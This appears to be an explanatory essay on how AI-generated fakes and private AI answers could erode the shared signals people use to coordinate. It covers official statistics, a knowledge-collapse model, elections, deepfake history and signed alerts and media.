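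Statistical agencies also use AI to process answers after people have given them. The US Census Bureau sorts people's descriptions of their jobs into categories, and it is replacing its older system for doing this with one that uses language models. Lynda Laughlin, a Census Bureau official, said that the older system had become less accurate as language changed and "the quality of responses has gotten worse", according to the National Academies' *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI Carefully*. The new system may well make fewer mistakes, but if a later version began to count some delivery drivers as warehouse workers, the figures would show a change in employment that hadn't happened. The bureau could catch this by also having people categorize a random sample of the answers.

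Accurate statistics can also lose their value if people merely suspect that AI has corrupted them. Cavallo and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of Americans distrusted official inflation figures. Those people's inflation expectations were, on average, 50% higher than other respondents'. Distrust may not have caused the whole difference, but people who correct an accurate figure for a nonexistent bias end up with a worse estimate.

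AI could make substitutes for official statistics better or worse. It could help a small team collect and classify prices, as Cavallo did using supermarket websites. It could also let a government's supporters publish 50 convincing but false price indexes, so that unions and employers no longer knew which one to use. Argentina had a mild version of this in 2012, when a think tank close to the government published an unofficial inflation rate of about 10%.

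Political pressure remains a more direct way to corrupt official figures. In August 2026 the US Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The new version is dated one day after the department's Census Bureau published an unusual report with claims about voting by non-citizens. The change doesn't show that anyone has falsified a statistic. But a government that wanted to falsify one might find it easier if AI did more of the work, because fewer employees would be able to notice. Argentines learned about the manipulation partly because INDEC's staff saw it and told them.

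## Can accurate AI answers also weaken shared knowledge?

Argentina's official inflation rate did harm because it was false. AI might weaken shared knowledge in two ways even if its answers are correct. People who get their answers privately may not know what others have learned, and people who get good advice without effort may stop doing the work that adds to public knowledge. Surveys show that people are quickly turning to AI for answers, but there is much less evidence that this causes either harm.

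### Private answers

If the resident and the driver each ask an AI assistant about a hurricane, both may get a correct answer, but each still has to guess whether the other will come, just as when the city texted them separately. The soap opera in Arias's study likewise had no detectable effect on villagers who heard it at home.

Private answers from AI assistants could also change how people check a warning. After Hawaii's false missile alert, many people looked at social media and at what those around them were doing. Someone who asks an assistant instead may find out sooner whether the threat is real, but won't see whether other people know too.

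In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) takes this idea to its extreme in a thought experiment about a woman called Maya, whose AI generates everything she reads and watches. A colleague mentions a documentary about a disaster on Everest. Maya has seen one too, but doesn't ask if it was the same film, because AI made hers for her alone. Sarkar accepts that wars and pandemics would still affect everyone in such a world, but argues that people would interpret them through different private stories.

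Sarkar also offers the counterargument that an AI tutor that showed people conflicting evidence might make them better judges of the news than broadcasting ever did. That would help Maya work out what is true, though she would still have to guess what her colleagues had concluded.

### How far people have moved

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of people across the countries surveyed had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Many others see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

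Some of this AI use replaces visits to public sources. People who get information from AI told Simon's team that they now use search engines and news sources less. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. AI answers may not explain the whole fall.

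People's news habits have changed less. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Social media and video networks reach 54% of people with news and television reaches 52%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Including chatbots with social media and video networks raises the 54% only to 56%, so most people who get news from chatbots must also get it from those networks.

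Social media feeds already show different people different things, so chatbots are not replacing a single evening bulletin that the whole country watches. But a reader can usually tell from a post's comments and view count that others have read it, and a chatbot's answer normally has neither.

Two details in the Reuters Institute's findings make the shift look less worrying. In the 27 countries where it asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So nearly half of chatbot news users say they regularly visit a page that others can read too, though people may exaggerate how often they do this. Google also showed a row of news reports instead of an AI summary for some searches about breaking news. People would make those searches in an emergency, when they most need to act together.

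AI answers aren't always accurate, either. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

### What if everyone gets the same answer?

A few widely used AI models might give people more similar answers than thousands of websites and social media accounts do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that views could become too uniform if most people rely on assistants trained on similar data for similar purposes. It also warns that assistants that tailor information to each user could trap people in separate "silos". The paper doesn't measure which effect is stronger.

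Uniform answers help people coordinate only if those people know the answers are uniform. Suppose 80% of the people in New Orleans ask an assistant about the hurricane, every assistant tells them to go to the statue, and everyone who gets this answer is willing to go if others will. A resident who knows all this is 80% sure of meeting the driver. Going is worth 3 × 0.8 − 2, or 0.4, so she goes. Now suppose the assistants give the same answers, but she thinks they tailor their advice and that only three-quarters of users got the answer she did. She is then only 60% sure of meeting the driver, so going is worth −0.2 and she stays home.

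A user also has to believe that other people trust the answers. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. So a user who trusts her assistant can't assume that her neighbours would trust it too.

Uniform answers also share a drawback with the flood forecast in Morris and Shin's model, because a mistake misleads everyone at once.

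People can coordinate without getting identical answers, though. A traffic light shows red to one driver and green to another, and both can cross safely because they know how traffic lights work. Similarly, an evacuation service could send each family to a different statue and tell each bus where to go. People would need common knowledge of how the service worked, but not of every message it sent. But today's assistants come from competing companies, and a user has little reason to think her assistant's advice fits with the advice a stranger gets.

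### How good advice could drain public knowledge

The second argument concerns the supply of knowledge. When a software engineer tracks down a rare fault, her main reward is a working system. If she also posts the solution on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, she gains little, but other engineers can use it for years. If an AI assistant fixes the fault for her, she has nothing new to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when many people are in her position.

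In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how financial markets work. It also depends on facts about the person's own situation, such as how soon they will need their savings, but those facts are useless without the general knowledge. Someone who makes an effort to learn gains insight into their own situation and also adds slightly to the community's general knowledge. The addition is too small to benefit that person noticeably, so people consider only the private insight when they decide how much effort to make.

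AI gives each person advice about their own situation, which improves their decisions today. But the better the advice, the less people gain from learning for themselves, so they put less effort into it. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and in the basic version of the model only human effort can renew it.

Suppose general knowledge has a precision of 4, which means an error variance of 1/4. This year's learning adds 4, raising the precision to 8 and reducing the variance to 1/8. Changes in the world then add 1/8 to the variance. This brings the precision back to 4, so learning has exactly replaced the knowledge that went out of date.

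Now suppose AI advice halves people's effort, so learning adds only 2 a year. Precision falls to 3.4 after a year and would eventually settle at about 3.1 if effort stayed at that level. But people gain less from studying their own situation when they have less general knowledge to combine with what they learn, so they cut their effort again and general knowledge falls further.

### When does knowledge collapse?

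Whether this spiral stops depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for learning shrinks. When general knowledge is already scarce, cutting it to a quarter roughly halves the reward for effort and reduces the effort needed to maintain that knowledge to about a sixteenth. Knowledge then recovers if people cut their effort to a quarter, which is still more than enough, but keeps falling towards zero if they cut it to 1/32, which is too little.

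The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, a very strong response in which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. A student above this line who studied ten hours a week would cut back to less than about six and a half hours if the reward fell by 10%.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI advice reduces general knowledge but doesn't create a trap. If it is above 4 and the advice isn't too accurate, general knowledge has a threshold. A community above the threshold keeps a high level of general knowledge, while one that falls below it eventually loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the community started with.

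Even without a trap, very accurate AI can leave people worse off than moderately accurate AI, because they lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from slightly better advice.

Better pooling of knowledge has the opposite effect. People in the model share general knowledge only within separate "islands". If two islands merge, twice as many people contribute to the same pool. General knowledge rises, the threshold falls, and the community can withstand more accurate AI. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) lists public forums, professional networks and internet search as real-world examples of pooling. But for very large communities, each tenfold increase in size adds only about the same amount to the AI accuracy they can withstand.

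Real forums show signs of the first step, in which people contribute less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to similar platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't prove that programmers are producing less knowledge, because they may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites. Their knowledge would still be less public, since outsiders can't read those discussions.

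### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure how strongly effort responds to AI, although the threshold depends on it. Doctors, lawyers and engineers must train to get a licence and may be sued for mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a chatbot gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect a weaker response in professions like medicine. People might even use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and publish what they find.

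Researchers could estimate how people respond to AI assistants by comparing teams before and after they get them. But Kallel and El Louadi warn that this would capture only the short-term effect, while a collapse of shared knowledge would depend on how people behaved over a much longer period.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model has the same preferences and that generations don't overlap. These assumptions matter because a few people who kept learning regardless of the reward could prevent a complete collapse. In the example above, learning originally added 4 a year. If enthusiasts went on adding 0.1 a year after everyone else had stopped, general knowledge would settle at about 0.85, roughly a fifth of its original level. The loss would still be serious, but the community could recover if other people started learning again.

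AI could make the same kind of steady contribution. Kallel and El Louadi criticise the assumption that AI creates no general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 also count against the assumption, since anyone can build on a published proof.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They call the assumption reasonable where checking an answer is slow or costly, but make an exception for fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. In an extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. General knowledge then can't fall to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But AI that gives better advice will probably make more discoveries too. Kallel and El Louadi use a simplified version of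 the model to show that general knowledge could then grow as AI improves.

A complete collapse of mathematical knowledge therefore looks implausible. The model is more relevant to questions that a proof can't settle, such as how a new disease spreads or which streets flood first. AI can help answer them, but someone still has to examine the patients or measure the water.

Two other models from 2026 reach similarly pessimistic conclusions. *Cognitive Debt* treats a society's ability to check AI's output as a public good, which each person erodes slightly by letting AI do their thinking. In Wu, Kang and colleagues' *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, heavy reliance on AI reduces both human ability and the quality of the data used to train later AI models. The two papers add little evidence, because both assume that relying on AI weakens people's own thinking. Wu and colleagues also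 acknowledge that they haven't tested their model against real data.

### What the model leaves out

Acemoglu and colleagues use "coordination failure" to mean a failure between generations, in which people make little effort because earlier generations left them little knowledge to build on. Nobody in the model gains from matching what someone else does at the same time. Everyone on an island also sees all of that island's public knowledge, so the model can't show what happens when a signal stops being public.

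Weaker shared knowledge matters for coordination because people who want to act together need an accurate signal to follow. Suppose a flood forecast relies partly on residents who watch the river and report its level. If AI assistants start telling these residents when to leave, fewer of them may send reports, and the forecast would get worse. Households that still rely on it would leave at about the same time as each other, but more often at the wrong time.

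An AI service could solve that problem by collecting every household's observations and sending each household a private departure time. In the model, this would count as excellent pooling. But a family that had to share a bus or a narrow road would also want to know whether its neighbours would follow their instructions.

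## Could separate failures add up to a catastrophe?

So far, AI has done little lasting damage by way of shared signals. A fake picture stopped trains in Lancaster for an hour and a half, and some people refused to believe that Netanyahu was alive. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as harm to some 800 million people. To cause harm on that scale, failures like these would have to meet four further conditions:

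- The substitutes for a failed signal fail too.
- Several signals fail together.
- This coincides with a shock that needs fast joint action.
- The harm becomes irreversible before trust recovers.

### An invented pandemic

Suppose a new virus reaches a port city, and 200 people have it by the time doctors notice. Infections double every four days. Health workers can trace the contacts of about 1,000 infected people, so they can contain the outbreak only if people start staying at home within about nine days. Five neighbouring countries also need to close their borders, because a single open border would let the virus through. If each government has the same payoffs as the resident and the driver in New Orleans, it will act only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all four of the others will. If the others decide independently, each has to be just over 90% likely to act.

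Now suppose forgers use AI to fake and publish dozens of health ministry case counts, footage of empty hospital wards, and a recording of the minister admitting that the virus is a hoax.

The forgeries do little harm if people can turn to another source. Hospitals, laboratories and foreign health agencies can count cases, much as Argentines found other ways to measure inflation. But Argentina's substitutes had years to build a reputation, and the health workers have nine days. In the first week hardly anyone outside a few hospitals has seen a patient, so people can't check the count as they could check prices in a supermarket. Governments may also choose different substitutes. If one relies on a laboratory that has found 150 cases and another on a hospital network that reports 900, each may doubt that the other will act. The health ministers can probably settle this by telephone, but millions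 of citizens who have to stay at home can't.

Distrust of one signal doesn't always spread to others. People who distrust the case count might still respond to a phone alert or to their own doctor. After Hawaii's false missile alert, people said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. But the same AI tools can imitate a minister, a doctor and an alert. The same government may also issue the count, the alert and the minister's statement, so someone who decides that the government is lying may ignore all three. And if people ask one chatbot to check everything, it may make the same mistake each time.

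Timing also matters, because forgers can choose a moment when people are already afraid, as the Lancaster forger did. If pandemics started at random and a country's signals were out of action for one week in every hundred, a pandemic would have only a 1% chance of starting in one of those weeks. But a crisis also gives people a reason to look for reliable sources, and the German readers visited their newspaper more often just after failing to recognise AI pictures.

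False share prices recovered within minutes, but a virus keeps spreading after people start to believe the case count. If infections double every four days, a 12-day delay leaves eight times as many. But losing the chance to contain an outbreak isn't yet a catastrophe. At the same pace, the virus would need 22 doublings, or 88 days, to spread from 200 people to 800 million. Long before then, people would see their neighbours fall ill, which a forger can't easily hide, and they could still save many lives by staying at home.

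Lost signals would turn a pandemic into a catastrophe only if early action would have worked and late action would not. That may be true of only a fairly narrow range of pandemics. If a virus spreads slowly, people have time to get over their confusion, while a very infectious one may escape even if everyone believes the warnings. COVID-19 spread around the world before convincing AI fakes were common. A nuclear crisis might leave only minutes to act, and nobody could undo a launch, but the outcome would depend much more on a few leaders with private channels than on the public.

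### How a common cause changes the odds

The chance that these failures all happen depends heavily on whether they are connected. As a made-up example, suppose a dangerous pandemic has begun and each of four things has a 20% chance of happening: people stop trusting the case count, the substitutes fail, other official signals fail, and trust recovers too late. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

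Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a hostile government runs a large forgery campaign during the pandemic, and that the campaign raises the chance of each failure from 5% to 80%. Each failure is still 20% likely overall, but the failures now tend to happen together, so the chance of all four rises to 8.2%.

| | Independent failures | Failures with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each failure | 20% | 20% |
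| Chance of all four in a pandemic | 1 in 625 | 1 in 12 |
| Chance per decade, if a dangerous pandemic has a 10% chance of starting | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 122 |

The common cause makes the disaster about 50 times more likely, even though no single failure becomes more likely. A weaker common cause has a much smaller effect. If each failure had a 40% chance with the campaign and a 15% chance without it, all four would happen in about 1 in 180 pandemics.

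If failures share a cause, multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities understates the chance that they all happen. Dividing a disaster into more steps can also make it look unlikely. Five steps that are each 80% likely give a 33% chance of disaster, and ten give 11%. A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways the same disaster might happen. These calculations show that knowing whether signals fail together matters more than knowing exactly how often each one fails, but they don't give the probability of a catastrophe.

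### Harm that builds up slowly

A gradual decline in a society's ability to recover could also be a common cause of separate failures. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI might lead to human extinction or a permanent collapse. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI pursuing a destructive goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions spread through connected systems and make one another worse. They weaken society until, past some threshold, even a modest shock can set off a collapse.

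Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have created distrust, which makes it harder to restore order. Countries can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

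In this story, the cyberattack starts the disaster, and lost trust makes recovery harder. A blackout across three continents might be catastrophic even if everyone believed every official announcement. Kasirzadeh presents the story as a thought experiment, gives no probability for it, and leaves finding the thresholds to later research.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become a global one, as COVID-19 did. That is true, but connections also let places that still have power help those without it. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as a reason to monitor them and build simulations. But until someone specifies which measurements would show that a threshold is near, almost any bad news could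 seem to support the theory.

Grey and Segerie place the erosion of shared knowledge among these accumulative risks, but they list coordination failures separately, as something that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. Lost signals can therefore matter by weakening coordination, even if they never cause a disaster by themselves. Suppose three unrelated threats each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade. If poor coordination doubles each chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 3% to about 6%.

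Some essays on online forums about AI risk describe a loop in which fakes that are easy to produce make checking harder, so people check less and trust less, which makes it more worthwhile to produce fakes. In this account, distrust then spreads from personal relationships to courts and regulators, and eventually to international agreements. Governments then can't agree to limit dangerous AI because they disagree about whether it is dangerous.

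The essays give examples of individual failures, such as a fake recording of a candidate that circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 election, but they don't show that one level of failure caused the next. They also assert that checking can't keep up with faking, and that beyond some point distrust may lead to more distrust. Yet Reuters dated Netanyahu's café video using ordinary photographs, and a newspaper that catches most fakes can gain readers. Treaties also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, as when talks on inspections to enforce the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001.

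### Why confusion can protect a dictator

Nearly everyone in the pandemic wants the outbreak to end, but in politics some people benefit when others can't act together. In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) use this to explain why the same disinformation might strengthen Russia's government and weaken American democracy.

They distinguish common political knowledge, which people in a society broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which people disagree about. Common political knowledge is a looser idea than common knowledge in game theory.

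In a democracy, people disagree about policy and don't know who will win the next election. Farrell and Schneier think this uncertainty is useful, because it makes parties compete to offer better solutions. But people must agree on how elections work, agree that their votes count, and know who the parties are and what they stand for.

An autocracy needs people to agree on who is in charge and who will stay in charge. It benefits if they don't know how many others oppose the government or who might join forces against it. Before the Arab Spring, Tunisia's government required everyone to support it publicly, which hid how many people hated it. Facebook made it easier for Tunisians to tell one another that they hated the government. When an incident set off a protest, they quickly organised mass demonstrations.

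The statue game shows why confusion helps such a government. Suppose a protester gains 1 if enough other people turn up, and loses 9 if they don't, because the police arrest her. She goes only if she is at least 90% sure that enough others will. If fake opposition groups and invented opinion polls reduce her confidence from 95% to 85%, she stays at home, even if her opinion of the government hasn't changed.

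In a democracy, similar doubts can stop people from doing what the system depends on. After an election, officials have to certify the result, courts have to uphold it, and the losers have to give up power. Each takes a risk by acting if the others won't. Farrell and Schneier conclude that attempts to "flood" public debate can therefore harm democracies in ways they don't harm autocracies. They also consider attacks on common political knowledge by a country's own politicians just as threatening as attacks by foreigners.

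This theory is plausible, but the effect has not been measured, and the theory predates generative AI. Confusion can also harm autocracies, because rulers sometimes need accurate information, as they did during China's famine. In the invented pandemic, an autocrat might find it easier to order everyone to stay at home, but local officials might hide the first 200 cases.

### Photographic fakes before AI

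The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that videos let us check what people say without having to trust anyone. On this view, deepfakes change video because viewers now have to trust whoever made it. Some sceptics question whether convincing fakes will do much damage.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies that viewers have always depended on other people. Someone who looks at a news photograph relies on a profession that discourages and punishes fakery, just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it. Deepfakes that deceive people make recordings less reliable, but so do misleading edits and old footage presented as new. Habgood-Coote therefore sees deepfakes as making an existing problem worse.

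Photographers were altering pictures almost as soon as photography began. Many 19th-century outdoor photographers combined separate photographs of land and sky because early cameras couldn't capture both well. In 1869, after William Mumler sold "spirit photographs" that seemed to show ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the Paris Commune, the city's radical government of 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors and pasted the heads of Commune members onto their bodies to depict atrocities. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to recreate naval battles from the Spanish-American War.

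People kept using photographs, largely because journalism changed. In the 1880s, reporters commonly invented details to make stories more colourful. By the late 1890s they had begun to define themselves by their commitment to facts, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers later built trust in the same way.

Some of Habgood-Coote's evidence is out of date. The paper describes most deepfakes as crude and hard to make, citing a 2022 video of Ukraine's president in which his head didn't sit properly on his neck. By 2025, the German newspaper readers did barely better than chance at picking out which pictures AI had made. But the main argument still stands, because it depends on professional standards, not on viewers' ability to spot fakes.

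A more serious difficulty is that the new standards took decades to develop, while health workers in the invented pandemic have nine days. Some American newspapers were still printing staged or composite pictures in the 1920s. An anonymous forger also has no professional reputation to lose, so standards protect people only if they can tell which pictures come from someone who follows those standards. Forgers can sometimes get fakes past the professionals too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some before OpenAI stopped the operation.

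### What happened in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, commentators warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted harms didn't appear. They argue that other things, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI.

For a flood of AI-made misinformation to change an election, AI has to increase misinformation more than it increases reliable information, people have to see the misinformation, and it has to influence them. Simon and Altay think the main obstacle is getting people to see it, because people have limited attention and mostly rely on a few sources they trust.

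They also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. For example, people who dislike vaccines are much more likely than others to visit anti-vaccine websites. The internet already has plenty of false stories for people who want them, and anyone can make another by putting a false caption on an old picture. Making misinformation easier to produce has little effect if demand is already met.

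Even messages that reach people usually have little effect. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which contact from American campaigns had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. In a third study, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or whether people considered the election legitimate.

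This evidence is strong for advertising, but the demand argument applies less well to a sudden emergency. People may receive a false evacuation order on their phones without looking for news that suits their politics, and they may have no trusted report to compare it with. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available, but they doubt that it would outperform other content even then.

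### A larger test in November 2026

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the adverts. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) describes one that showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

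Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the adverts didn't change how people voted. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without them. Javaid's overall finding is roughly what Simon and Altay would have expected, even after an enormous increase in spending.

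The voting itself also went well. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reports small glitches but few major problems. Election officials had prepared for federal interference, which didn't happen on the scale they had feared. Experts told Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, that decisive margins had helped. Those margins make the midterms a weak test of whether Americans can still agree on a result, because a few doubtful ballots hardly matter when one side wins easily. Agreement would have been much harder if control of Congress had depended on 500 votes in one district.

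Voters also had more capable AI models to consult than in 2024, though most didn't ask them about the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about it. When chatbots were tested on questions about who could vote and when, where and how to do it, their answers were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If each of those people had asked one such question, about one American adult in 150 to 250 would have received a wrong answer. That is too few to disrupt a national election, but it could matter in a very close race.

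Ahmed reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, but most couldn't identify AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. One of the six was the older ChatGPT-4o, so the results may understate what the newest models can do. However, follow-up tests in October still found significant flaws in the models' safeguards.

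The sceptics' case therefore held up well on persuasion but less well on voters' ability to check facts, because a voter who asked a chatbot whether a video was real might have received a confident wrong answer.

### What studies of persuasion can miss

The main reply to the sceptics is that studies of persuasion don't measure what people think others believe. Farrell and Schneier's theory explains why this matters in an election. Suppose a governor's race ends with a margin of 500 votes, and 90% of the losing candidate's supporters privately think the count was honest. If the candidate wrongly believes that only 40% of them do, he may fear that conceding would end his career. The supporters may also keep quiet, because each thinks the others are angry. A survey would show that few supporters believed the false story about fraud, yet the candidate might still refuse to concede.

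The Facebook and Instagram experiment came closest to testing this, because it measured views of the election's legitimacy. But it compared people who saw political adverts with people who didn't, while the rest of the country went on seeing them. If the adverts made everyone less sure of what everyone else believed, the experiment could miss the effect, because it would appear in both groups, who live among the same neighbours and watch the same politicians. Arias avoided this problem in Mexico by varying whether people heard the soap opera together or alone.

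Simon and Altay also report an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but they were too sceptical of true news. This combination makes a population hard to fool, but it also makes people less likely to believe a true warning.

Yet people can still accept important news quickly. Simon and Altay point out that people promptly believed the 2022 reports of Queen Elizabeth II's death and Russia's attack on Ukraine, mostly because they trusted journalists and the reports agreed. Each person could also be fairly sure that everyone else had heard and believed the news. The threat model has to explain why this would stop happening, but a gap in studies of persuasion only leaves open the possibility that common knowledge has weakened, without providing evidence that it has.

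### What would count against the threat model

A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the threat model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is right, and that if it is right, the chance of a catastrophe each decade is 1 in 122. After ten years without one, they should still think there is a 49.8% chance that the model is right.

Smaller emergencies are more informative because they happen more often. Suppose the threat model predicts that in 40% of large emergencies, people will fail to act together because they doubt a true warning, or doubt that others believe it. Suppose the sceptics predict 10%. If researchers study ten emergencies and find only one such failure, someone who began at 50% should now be only about 9% sure of the threat model. The test would be fair only if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure. Otherwise,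 it would be easy to blame distrust for problems that had other causes.

Researchers could also ask people each year whether they trust emergency alerts and how many of their neighbours they think trust them. If AI is weakening common knowledge, people's estimates of their neighbours' trust should fall as fakes become more common, perhaps even while their own trust stays the same. If both held steady for several years in places with many forged alerts, that would be strong evidence against the threat model.

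Researchers could test separately for a common cause. After a convincing forgery of one signal, such as a health ministry's case count, they could measure whether people also became less willing to act on storm warnings or believe election results. If people usually lost trust only in the forged signal, 1 in 625 would be a better guide to the risk than 1 in 12, at least in treating the failures as independent.

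The most revealing political test would be a very close national election with many convincing fakes. If the losing side's officials certified the result on time and most of its supporters expected one another to accept it, the threat model would have failed where, according to Farrell and Schneier's theory, a democracy is most vulnerable. If the officials refused to certify it, researchers would still have to determine whether the fakes were the cause, because politicians could dispute close results long before AI.

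## Which protections would keep a signal trusted?

In the invented pandemic, forgers could do harm because people couldn't quickly tell the health ministry's real case count from dozens of fakes. A digital signature that only the ministry could produce would let people identify the real count, but it wouldn't show whether that count was right. It would also do little for coordination if people doubted that others had checked the signature.

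### How a digital signature works

The ministry's computer first creates two linked keys. The ministry keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing and checking then take three steps:

1. The ministry's computer calculates a short number, or fingerprint, from the text. Changing one digit of the case count would change the fingerprint.
2. It uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which it attaches to the text.
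3. A reader's phone calculates the fingerprint again from the text it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

This example uses tiny numbers to show how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7 and the fingerprint is 4. The ministry raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The phone raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint.

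A forger who sees only 33 and 3 has to work out the 7. That is easy here because 33 is small enough to factor into 3 × 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 20, and 7 works because multiplying it by the 3 the forger can see gives 21, one more than 20. Real keys usually contain a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one that large.

The phone also has to check that the public key belongs to the ministry and not to the forger. It normally does this with a certificate, which is a signed statement from another organisation that the key is the ministry's. That organisation's key may need a certificate too, and the chain ends at one of a few "anchor" keys that the phone accepts without further proof.

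### Signed alerts

Most American phone and broadcast alerts pass through FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). To use it, a county signs an agreement with FEMA and receives a certificate. FEMA also records which area the county may alert and for which dangers. The county's software digitally signs each alert, and IPAWS checks the signature and the permissions before it passes the alert to mobile networks and broadcasters. A forger would have to steal a county's key or break into its system to send a false alert through IPAWS.

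The last step, from the mast to the phone, has been easier to attack. In *This is Your President Speaking*, Lee and colleagues (2019) built a transmitter that imitated a mobile mast and sent fake presidential alerts. Nearby phones displayed them because the phones had no signature to check. The researchers estimated that four such transmitters could reach about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium, which could start a crowd crush but couldn't deceive a whole country.

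The signature is also lost when someone forwards a screenshot of an alert, and anyone could have faked the screenshot. A properly authorised alert can still be false, as Hawaii's was.

### Signed pictures and videos

The main provenance system for media files is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a signed record of where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

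A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the signed statements since they were signed. It can't reveal an unrecorded edit or show that the scene was real, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. For example, a camera could sign an unedited video of an actor dressed as a president.

A signature on the New Year video would have done little for Gabon's government in 2018. It would only have confirmed that the video came from the government, which nobody doubted. Critics suspected the government itself. Netanyahu's office had the same problem with the people who thought it was hiding his death. Footage signed by an independent source, such as a news agency's camera, would have been more useful in both cases.

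Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the signed record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An invisible watermark in the picture can sometimes survive and let a checker find the full record, though Ferrara warns that people can weaken or remove watermarks too.

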